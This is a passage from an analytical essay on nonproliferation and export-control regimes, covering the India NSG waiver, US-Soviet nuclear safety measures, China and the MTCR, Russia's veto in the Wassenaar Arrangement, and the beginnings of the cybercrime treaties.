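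Most of this came from the denial of supplies, and very little from India's lack of a seat in the NSG. The 2008 decision shows the difference, because it let India buy fuel and reactors without making it a member, and India's reactors recovered even though it still had no vote on the rules. The effect of exclusion was political. Indian governments of different parties described the whole system as discriminatory, and after the 1998 tests Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser who soon became foreign minister, called it "nuclear apartheid". This made it politically risky for any Indian leader to accept limits, even ones that might have suited the country.

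### The price of an exception

The United States began pressing for the exception in 2005. It wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It also agreed to follow the group's export rules and repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons.

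Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted tougher conditions on the waiver for India. The NSG decides by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it, and they gave way only after heavy American lobbying. India kept eight reactors closed to inspectors and retained the right to decide whether future ones would be civilian. It did not have to stop making bomb material. Imported fuel for the civilian reactors also allowed it to use more of its own uranium for weapons.

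Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it. In 2009 it began blocking talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, arguing that the waiver would let India build up a larger stock. China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, saying that an earlier agreement covered them, but the United States disagreed. The waiver gave both countries a precedent to cite, but it is unclear how much of this it caused, since Pakistan had opposed such a treaty on similar grounds before and China had been supplying Pakistan for decades.

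India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members first agree on criteria for all countries outside the NPT. Several other governments also had doubts, but China's opposition was the most determined, and India was still outside the group in 2025. India's supporters point out that France helped to found the group 17 years before it signed the NPT. Opponents reply that the treaty had always recognised France as a nuclear power, but does not recognise India as one.

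China's argument about the treaty is reasonable, and it also serves China's interest in holding back India and protecting Pakistan. China was itself outside the NSG until 2004, when it joined with American support and gained a veto. India would also gain a veto if it joined, and could use it to keep Pakistan out permanently.

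## Nuclear safety measures shared between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and to avoid a nuclear war that neither intended. Between 1962 and 1988, Washington told Moscow about a lock for nuclear weapons, and the two governments set up a direct line, agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, and measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The arms race continued despite these measures, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

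### A lock for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A switch inside the weapon blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. The soldiers looking after the weapon don't know the code and would receive it only with permission to fire. The earliest locks had four-digit codes. A thief who tried one every ten seconds could get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so later versions had longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. Designers also put the switch where it is hard to wire around. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, quotes one designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. PALs guard against unauthorized use but do little to prevent accidents in fires or plane crashes, for which weapons have separate safety devices.

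American officials first wanted the locks because of their own allies. By the early 1960s, the United States had sent thousands of nuclear weapons to Europe, some of them for use by allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt" to fire one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that extra safety would reduce readiness. President Kennedy overruled such doubts in June 1962 with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

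The same reasoning applied to Soviet weapons. If a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders, Americans would die, so a lock on that missile would protect American cities even if Moscow did nothing in return. The lock also would not increase the missile's range or explosive force. Washington therefore didn't need to trust Moscow before telling it about the idea.

The best-documented route was a public speech. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan. An academic journal printed the speech the following year, so any Soviet diplomat could read it. Later accounts also mention informal conversations with Soviet scientists, but these are harder to document, and Bellovin warns that the history of PALs is not fully on record.

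The evidence suggests that Americans told the Soviet Union what coded locks on nuclear weapons did and why they were worth having, but left Soviet engineers to build their own. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs", but the article they cite, Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), describes sharing only the general concept. Soviet engineers did eventually build coded locks, though it is unclear whether they needed the American explanation to do so.

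### Why China and Pakistan got less

By the 1990s the general idea of putting locks on nuclear warheads was no longer secret, and a country that wanted American help with them would have wanted the engineering details. Those details are more sensitive because the best place for a lock is deep inside the warhead, and explaining how to fit one may mean discussing how the warhead works.

Most of what the public knows about the later decisions comes from a November 2007 New York Times article by David Sanger and William Broad, who relied heavily on unnamed officials. They reported that the Clinton administration had declined to share PALs with China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. After 11 September 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing them with Pakistan but decided it could not. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) treats the article as settling the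 question. The article probably does settle what Washington decided, but its account of the reasons depends on the reliability of the officials who gave them.

The United States reportedly refused to give Pakistan the locks partly for legal reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its recognised nuclear powers, which do not include Pakistan, to help any other country make nuclear weapons. A lock arguably makes a bomb safer without helping anyone to make one, but other governments might have seen the transfer as approval of Pakistan's arsenal. According to the same article, Pakistani officials had doubts too, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

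China is a recognised nuclear power, so this part of the treaty was not an obstacle, although American secrecy law still restricted what officials could tell any foreign government about warheads. The two countries' weapons scientists also had some contact. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, hosted a Chinese delegation in 1978. At a dinner in Washington the next year, Agnew chatted with the physicist K.C. Wang without knowing that Wang had led experimental work on China's bomb. This led to an invitation to China, and Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur test site. He brought home rock samples, which American scientists wanted to help them interpret the tremors from Chinese tests.

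Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks Americans exaggerate how much theft contributed to China's weapons programme and overlook what cooperation achieved. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing warhead designs, and contacts between American and Chinese laboratories broke down.

There was also a strategic reason for caution. Analysts have generally believed that China and Pakistan kept many of their warheads separate from their missiles in peacetime, which prevents an unauthorised launch and requires no electronics. If a government relied on good locks instead and kept assembled missiles in the field, thieves would find the weapons harder to use, but the weapons would be closer to use in a crisis.

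The United States helped Pakistan in other ways. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts the aid at about $100 million in training and equipment, and says that American law and Pakistani sensitivities limited its scope. Public descriptions of the programme are fragmentary, partly because it was secret. The Columbia Journalism Review (2007) criticised the New York Times for staying silent about it for three years. Sanger and Broad mention earlier American help to France and Russia on sensitive nuclear security matters, so Washington did not always refuse such help.

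### The hotline

Both governments learned how slowly they communicated during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that suggested a way out. It took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full, because staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections. Before the Americans had worked out how to reply, a second, tougher message arrived.

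In June 1963 the two governments agreed in Geneva to set up a direct communications link, which opened on 30 August. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent over a wire, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave leaders time to think and made translation mistakes less likely. The cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

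The hotline's designers made sure neither country had to reveal its codes. Operators combined each message with a single-use tape of random characters, and the recipients needed a matching tape to read it. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy. The encryption machines were a Norwegian model that anyone could buy. The two sides also swapped teleprinters, so that Moscow could print English and Washington could print Russian.

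Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Soviet warships were watching the carriers, and a Soviet commander might have thought that the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson therefore used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to investigate the attack.

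Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline easily because it cost little, gave neither side a military advantage and followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders. It also treated the two countries as equals, giving each the same equipment and duties. But it worked in 1967 because both governments chose to use it. The military line between Washington and Beijing was also working in 2023, when China declined the American call about the balloon.

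### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet forces spent much of the 1960s harassing each other at sea. In May 1967 Soviet warships twice collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber making close passes by the carrier *Essex* crashed, killing the bomber's crew. Captains were under pressure not to give way, and a collision between armed ships could easily have led to shooting.

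The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs did the work and kept politics out of it. Both staffs understood the problem in the same way, since each had to worry about losing a ship through somebody else's bad seamanship. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet naval chief, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

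*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the rules of the U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A ship following another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Ships must not get in the way of a carrier launching or landing aircraft, and pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans resisted, so captains still had to judge what distance was safe.

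The agreement also gave the navies a routine way to handle complaints. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, and meet annually to review what happened. Admirals could thus discuss a captain's behaviour without a public quarrel between foreign ministries. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) credits the rapport between the delegation leaders, Admirals Weinel and Alekseyev, with helping the first review succeed. That review led to a 1973 protocol extending the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

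Pedrozo, citing another author, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The rules may not have caused the fall, because relations between the two countries were improving anyway. The war of October 1973 is a better test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo says there was no serious incident. Without the rules, one would have expected more trouble with so many ships in a small area and relations suddenly tense.

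The rules did not remove the navies' reasons for confronting each other. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that Moscow considered closed to them. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) describes aggressive Russian encounters with American ships, including two in the Mediterranean within a month. The navies still held their annual meetings, and in May 2021 they met in Moscow to review the past year's encounters, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

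The agreement gave Moscow prestige but no new weapons. The Soviet Union had traditionally been a land power, and Pedrozo notes that the agreement raised its navy's standing at home and abroad by giving it a direct relationship with the U.S. Navy. Washington could accept this because the Soviet fleet was already nearly equal to its own. Countries outside the agreement seem to have lost nothing by it. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and other NATO members followed.

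### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 grew out of a long argument about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Washington and Moscow signed the treaty in 1974, promising not to test any nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful nuclear explosions. By 1988, the US Senate had approved neither treaty because its members disagreed about whether the United States could detect a Soviet violation.

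Scientists could estimate the size of a distant explosion from the tremors it caused, but the estimate depended on the rock at the test site. In a simple version of the formula, the seismic magnitude *m* is *a* + 0.75 log₁₀*Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the site. The old, hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. If this raised *a* by 0.3, an analyst who used the Nevada value for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A permitted explosion of 150 kilotons would then appear to be about 375 kilotons.

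The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of violations and said the treaty did not guarantee verification. Many seismologists thought such accusations ignored the difference in rock between the American and Soviet test sites. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the treaty's limit.

The Reagan administration wanted a more direct measurement, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. A bigger explosion crushes it faster. *Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* presents CORRTEX as the alternative to remote seismic methods, which the administration considered too inaccurate. But CORRTEX requires foreigners at the test site, and Soviet negotiators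 preferred methods that worked from a distance.

Scientists outside government had already shown that access was possible. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the Soviet test site. The following year, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The specialists decided to settle the dispute by experiment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

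For the experiment, the United States exploded a nuclear bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 while Soviet scientists measured the explosion, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet explosion near Semipalatinsk. Each side could use the technique it favoured, and the scientists discussed the results together afterwards, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). Each country could compare the other's instruments with its own on the same explosion, so neither had to take them on trust.

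The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990. The rules let each side monitor the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, either by taking seismic readings inside the testing country or by measuring the shock wave at the site. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September, and they came into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with making ratification possible.

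Three things made this cooperation possible without a sudden crisis: Mikhail Gorbachev's more open foreign policy, scientists who knew one another's work, and a plan in which each country was both host and guest. The experiment mostly revealed how large two explosions were, which helped neither side build a better weapon. Some critics of American policy thought it solved the less important problem. They believed that verification was already good enough and that successive administrations used doubts about it to avoid discussing a complete test ban. The timing supports them to some extent. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so American scientists never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

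### Did cooperation depend on mutual vulnerability?

One objection to using these cases as a model is that Washington and Moscow had already accepted that each could destroy the other. A government that still hopes to win an arms race may not want to make confrontation safer, because fear of an accident helps keep its rival away. The day after the naval agreement, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which left both exposed to attack. The United States has never publicly accepted such mutual vulnerability with China.

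The earlier measures do not fit this objection well. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and many American strategists wanted to keep a clear lead. Leaders set up the hotline anyway because they agreed that an accidental war would be a disaster. Even a weaker Soviet Union could have destroyed several American cities. Agreeing on that danger was a much smaller concession than accepting that neither side should seek an advantage.

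Cooperation at sea also depended on both sides wanting the same freedoms. Soviet and American ships patrolled near each other's coasts, so safer encounters helped both countries. By contrast, American ships and aircraft gather intelligence close to China far more often than Chinese ones do near the United States. Chinese officials have argued that safety rules would encourage the American patrols they want to stop.

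Pedrozo opposes an incidents agreement with China from the American side. He points out that the two countries interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways, and that fishing boats and coastguard vessels, which a pact between navies would not cover, do much of the harassing. He also argues that a pact would force the US Navy to treat the Chinese navy as an equal, and might help the Chinese navy win a larger share of China's defence budget. The argument about status is much weaker now than in 2012, when Pedrozo counted 11 American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States.

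His argument about the law has held up better. Washington and Beijing agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea in November 2014 and added rules for aircraft a year later. These covered how pilots should behave when they met, but the two governments still had not agreed on whether the American planes should be there. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the entire previous decade.

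## Missile and arms export controls: China kept out, Russia let in

In 1987 the United States and six allies formed a supplier club, a group whose members coordinate what they export, and agreed on rules for exporting missiles. They wrote the rules without China, and when China applied to join in 2004, they and the newer members turned it down. As a non-member, China cut back its sales of complete missiles but went on supplying parts and expertise. In 1996 a larger supplier club agreed on rules for exporting arms and advanced technology. It admitted Russia and gave every member a veto, and Russia has held up new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

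### A line at 300 kilometres

The United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan negotiated the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) over four years. Its members agreed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and to be careful with the parts and technology for making them. The regime has no legal force, so each government applies the rules through its own laws. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, traces the 500-kilogram threshold to intelligence estimates that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much. The 300-kilometre threshold was the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history.

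According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, the regime's founders saw China as one of the countries to which they should restrict their own exports. They soon worried about China as a seller too. In the late 1980s it sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of about 2,500 kilometres, after the United States had refused to supply something similar. China's arms industry was also offering to export two smaller missiles, the M-9 and the M-11.

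The rules restricted the founders' own trade very little, since they hardly exported ballistic missiles, apart from the Trident missiles that the United States sold to Britain. The rules also left out piloted aircraft, which can deliver a nuclear bomb and which the United States sold in large numbers. China had an ageing air force and feared its neighbours' aircraft more than their missiles. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and Chinese officials later refused to discuss their missile dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the decision. Wolfsthal had little sympathy for China's missile sales but still called the American position a double standard.

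### Promises and shipments

American law requires sanctions on foreign companies that trade in missiles above the regime's limits, but the president can waive them. China cared about the sanctions partly because its state companies earned money by launching American satellites, which needed American export licences. Over the next 13 years, China made a series of promises.

| Date | What China did | What Washington did | What followed, according to American officials and press reports |
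|---|---|---|---|
| **November 1991 to February 1992** | Promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines | Lifted sanctions imposed in June 1991 | 34 M-11 missiles went to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| **October 1994** | Promised not to export missiles inherently able to exceed the limits | Lifted sanctions imposed in August 1993 | China helped Pakistan to build a missile factory |
| **November 2000** | Promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish a control list | Waived sanctions and resumed processing satellite licences | A Chinese company sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in early 2001 |
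| **August 2002** | Published export regulations and the list | Welcomed them but kept the sanctions it had imposed in 2001 | Chinese companies kept supplying missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran |
| **2004** | Applied to join the MTCR | Imposed new sanctions on Chinese companies and opposed admission | Chinese parts and materials still reached Iran, Pakistan and North Korea |

The 1994 promise was meant to end an argument over the M-11. China said the missile was within the rules because its range was 280 kilometres. But it could carry 800 kilograms that far, and American experts pointed out that it would exceed 300 kilometres with a load of 500 kilograms. In a joint statement with the United States that October, China accepted that the rules apply to a missile's inherent capability, whatever range the seller advertises. The two governments also said they would promote China's eventual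 membership. Chinese officials never said publicly that the M-11 was now covered, which Wolfsthal took as a sign of trouble to come.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether China had accepted the regime's list of controlled goods. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, found that a 1996 State Department fact sheet described China as committed to both the regime's guidelines and its list, while a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. The disagreement left Chinese exporters plenty of room to choose the narrower reading.

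Much of the evidence about the shipments comes from American intelligence, often leaked to newspapers, and Beijing denied a good deal of it. The Clinton administration took eight years to conclude formally that complete M-11s had reached Pakistan. It announced the finding in November 2000, after arranging to waive the sanctions that the finding required. The administration had a reason to be slow because it wanted good relations with China, so the official record may also leave out some transfers.

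China's missile exports changed. Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, reviewed known and alleged transfers from 1987 to 2020 and found that sales of whole ballistic missiles were relatively rare and mostly came before 1994. Most of the later sales stayed within the regime's formal limits, and Chinese manufacturers seem to have designed missiles to fit those limits. Of the paper's nine export models, the seven that became public after 2000 all carry payloads of less than 500 kilograms. The BP-12A, which Qatar displayed in 2017, carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometres.

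The trade in parts and expertise was harder to stop. Chinese suppliers sent gyroscopes, special steel and machine tools to missile programmes in several countries, and in 2011 a state-owned company shipped North Korea heavy vehicles, labelled as off-road trucks, that later carried long-range missiles in a parade. This kind of help can do more lasting damage than a sale of finished weapons, because a country with its own factory can keep building missiles and increase their range. Pakistan's Shaheen-2, which analysts believe derives from a Chinese design, can fly about 2,500 kilometres.

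### Sanctions, rewards or the hope of a seat

China's promises of 1991, 1994 and 2000 were all part of deals to lift or waive sanctions. China issued its 2002 regulations just before an American deputy secretary of state arrived in Beijing to prepare a presidential summit. Kan concludes that Beijing treated missile exports more as a matter between itself and Washington than as a commitment to international standards. That would explain why the promises had less effect over time. Once Washington had granted the waiver in November 2000, China had less to gain by stopping deliveries, and by 2002 American officials were complaining that it was still honouring contracts signed before the promise.

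Sanctions had a slower effect on some large companies. By 2006 the Chinese government and several state-owned arms manufacturers were seeking American training in export controls. The arms company NORINCO, which the United States had repeatedly sanctioned, set up an internal compliance programme. Yet in 2011 it and two other companies tried to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government $200 million of weapons despite a United Nations embargo. Sanctions had even less effect on traders with no American business to lose. The United States sanctioned one such trader, Li Fangwei (also known as Karl Lee), or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 for supplying Iran's missile programme.

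The prospect of membership influenced China less than sanctions and satellite contracts did, at least at first, and for several years China stayed outside the regime partly by its own choice. In 1998 President Clinton's advisers proposed supporting China's admission and allowing it more satellite launches in return for effective missile controls. China said it was "actively studying" the proposal but did not apply. When a reporter asked in 2000 why China did not join a regime whose limits it had just copied, an embassy spokesman replied that there was no rush and that others had drawn up the regime without China (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

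Beijing promised its control list in 2000 in exchange for the waiver, and its foreign minister did not write that China was ready to consider joining the regime until September 2003. The list therefore does not appear to have been preparation for membership, although the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* found it virtually identical to the regime's own. The hope of joining may have helped with the technical talks of 2004, in which Chinese officials compared their rules with the regime's, but most of the rules were already written by then.

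### Would a seat in 1987 have helped?

Some of the trouble might have been avoided if China had helped write the rules. Chen (1994), in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Non-Proliferation Issues*, argued that the dispute came from China's absence and that negotiators could have settled the definitions at the start. Wolfsthal replied that the two countries simply disagreed about how dangerous missile sales were. He pointed out that other states kept to the rules without having been founders. He added that if China would have won higher limits by taking part, its exclusion was fortunate.

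Two other negotiations support Wolfsthal's view. In 1991 the five permanent members of the Security Council began talks on restraining arms sales to the Middle East. China was a full participant, but it refused to let the talks cover missiles and walked out after the F-16 sale. It also took part in discussions on the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement under which countries give notice of missile launches. The code doesn't deny any country technology, and any state may join, but China stayed out, saying that the discussions had not resolved some of its concerns. Bondaz and colleagues think it mainly wanted to keep its missile forces secret.

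Chen's argument is stronger on the narrower point about the M-11. If Chinese experts had helped define range and payload, they would have found it harder to claim later that a missile carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres was within the limits. China would have lost that excuse, but it would probably still have wanted to arm Pakistan.

### The refusal in Seoul

When the MTCR's 34 members met in Seoul in October 2004, they needed consensus to admit anyone. An American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004) said there was no consensus on China because of doubts about its export controls and behaviour: "They're not there yet." Washington had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies in the preceding weeks. Ten other applicants also failed to get in. A year later the members did not take up China's application, although Britain and Russia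 were readier than the United States to recognise its progress.

Opponents of admission feared that China would gain a veto, access to shared intelligence and exemption from some American sanctions while its companies continued to sell. Zaborsky disagreed, reasoning that a regime meant to restrain exporters needed them as members. By 2004 it had added signatories that exported no missiles, and more such countries were waiting to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had followed the same reasoning about including exporters when it admitted China five months earlier.

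Chinese attitudes hardened after the refusal. Scholars in Beijing who had argued for stronger export controls gave way to others who described the MTCR as a tool of Western countries. China voted for United Nations resolutions supporting the Hague Code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, but has abstained since 2010. Its exports changed less than its language, and Bondaz and colleagues found no general return to selling long-range missiles. In 2020 China passed its first comprehensive export control law. The main possible exception is a newer medium-range missile that it reportedly sold to Saudi Arabia in 2007 with American approval. The evidence for that sale is poor, since one of the main Saudi sources proved unreliable, but American intelligence concluded by 2019 that China was helping the Saudis to expand their missile programme.

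India's applications give some idea of how China might have used a veto in the MTCR. In June 2016 China held up India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India joined the MTCR the same month. If China had been a member since 2004, it could have blocked India's entry there too.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The second group grew out of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which from 1950 restricted what the United States, its NATO allies and Japan sold to the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom eventually had 17 members, and any member government could veto a company's sale of a listed machine to the Soviet Union.

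The Soviet Union responded with spying, smuggling and copying. Its computer industry built imitations of IBM machines, and in the early 1980s it bought equipment for making quieter submarine propellers from a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company, both in CoCom countries. It was reacting to the denial of technology, and a seat on the committee would hardly have mattered to it while the embargo remained.

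CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States now wanted Russian arms factories to switch to civilian work, and an embargo made that harder. The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, a year after they began negotiating a successor. The hardest question was whether to include Russia. The United States wanted Russia to stop selling arms to Iran before joining, and in June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new contracts. That September the negotiators admitted Russia, along with Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

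The new Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where governments agreed to create it, covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members keep common lists of what to control and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. They decide by consensus. Their first full meeting, in April 1996, ended without agreement on the founding document, which they finished in July.

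CoCom members could block one another's sales. In Wassenaar, each government decides for itself what to export, but any member can block a change to the common lists. Joining therefore let Russia block changes to those lists without letting other members block its arms sales. Washington also lost leverage once Russia had joined. In November 2000, Moscow announced that it would no longer keep its promise about Iran, yet it remained a member.

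The arrangement still worked reasonably well for about 25 years. Members updated the lists nearly every year as technology changed. In 2003 they agreed to export shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles only to governments, a rule that would have been much less effective without Russia, one of the main producers. In 2013 they extended the lists to cover software for breaking into computers. China never joined, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*.

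### Russia's veto after 2022

Wassenaar was slow even before the war in Ukraine. The CSIS paper *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says that adding a technology to the list can take up to three years, with one plenary meeting a year and 42 members who all have to agree. Consensus gets harder to reach as a group grows. If every member has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, a group of seven passes 93% of proposals and a group of 42 passes 66%. If one of the 42 then starts objecting half the time, the figure falls to 33%, so in this example a single hostile member roughly doubles the share of proposals that fail.

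Since 2022 Russia has been that member. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that in 2023 three of the four main export control clubs had trouble agreeing on public statements, chairs and new categories of goods. Russia belongs to all three (the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar) but not to the fourth, the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons and also works by consensus. This comparison is the best evidence that Russia's presence, and not just the consensus rule, caused the trouble.

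Russia has also kept other countries out of Wassenaar. A Montenegrin government document, quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), says that Montenegro meets all the conditions for joining but that Russia has been obstructing new members for some time. The other members can't easily remove Russia, because expulsion also requires consensus. An analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024) says that Moscow values its seat for the status and for the power to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests".

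SIPRI found that members were still making small updates to the lists and holding technical discussions despite the obstruction. But the blocked proposals concerned new technologies, where an out-of-date list does the most harm. Quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment were moving from laboratories to markets while the main body for controlling them could not add them to its lists.

### Controls outside the club

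Other members began to act separately. In 2024 France and Britain introduced national controls on quantum computers, and Spain, Canada and the Netherlands adopted very similar ones. All five countries' controls covered computers with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Five governments are unlikely to have chosen the same threshold by chance, so they had evidently agreed on the technical details and then put them into national law without Russia. In September 2024 the United States issued its own controls and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gave others a commercial reason to follow.

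Russia's vetoes were a particular problem for the European Union because it built its common control list from lists that the international clubs had adopted. In May 2024 the EU's trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed ministers' commitment to write into EU law controls that other countries supported "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The EU added quantum computers and chip-making equipment to its common list in 2025.

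These measures limit the damage, but they are a poor substitute for a common list. A buyer refused by a French company can look for a member country that has not yet changed its law. When Norway introduced its controls, its government said they depended on as many countries as possible doing the same. Countries with small export control offices suffer most, since many copy the Wassenaar list and have few specialists to write their own. Exporters also have to check several national lists that may differ in small but important ways.

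Wassenaar is therefore a serious warning against admitting a rival. Its members gave Russia a veto when relations were good and could not take it back when relations collapsed. A group without Russia could have added quantum computers to its control list years earlier, for all its members at once. It could also have discussed weaknesses in its controls without Russian officials listening.

Defenders of the 1996 decision to admit Russia can answer that Wassenaar could not have bound Russia without including it. Russia was one of the world's largest arms exporters, its factories were desperate for foreign customers, and its absence would have left a large gap in the rule on shoulder-fired missiles. This is a good argument for the early years, but Wassenaar has bound its members only loosely, because its rules are political commitments that each government interprets for itself. Russia abandoned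 its promise about Iran less than six years after making it, and by 2022 the other members were getting very little Russian restraint in return for giving it a veto.

Membership in Wassenaar did not protect Russia from its partners either. In 2022 the EU, the United States and ten other countries restricted trade with Russia through their national systems. Russia can veto only common rules, so including it has delayed controls and made them uneven, but has not led to a complete loss of control.

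Most of that harm comes from the voting rule. The founders could instead have let a large majority add items to a supplementary list that bound only the governments that voted for it. Russia might then have refused to join, because it wanted to ensure the club was never directed against it. But the members that introduced matching controls after 2022 ended up with a very similar system, without a secretariat to keep the list or an agreed way for a country like Montenegro to take part.

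## Cybercrime treaties and rules for state conduct online

Russia helped negotiate the first major treaty on cybercrime, refused to sign it, and then spent years persuading the United Nations to write another. The UN adopted the second treaty in December 2024, and most of its substance comes from the first. Governments have also argued since 1998 about how their own hackers should behave, and they have moved those talks from small groups of experts to a forum open to every country.

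### A European treaty with four guests

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, set up a committee in 1997 to draft a treaty on cybercrime, because hackers could operate across borders faster than the police could. Two years earlier, an American government lawyer had asked investigators from a European capital whether their law would let them trace a computer break-in through a local university. After conferring, they said they did not know but would do it.

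The full committee included Russia and 40 other member states, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa as guests. Most of the legal debate took place in a smaller drafting group, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a commemorative edition of the treaty. The book lists officials from 11 countries in that group, none of them from Russia. China, India and Brazil took part in neither body.

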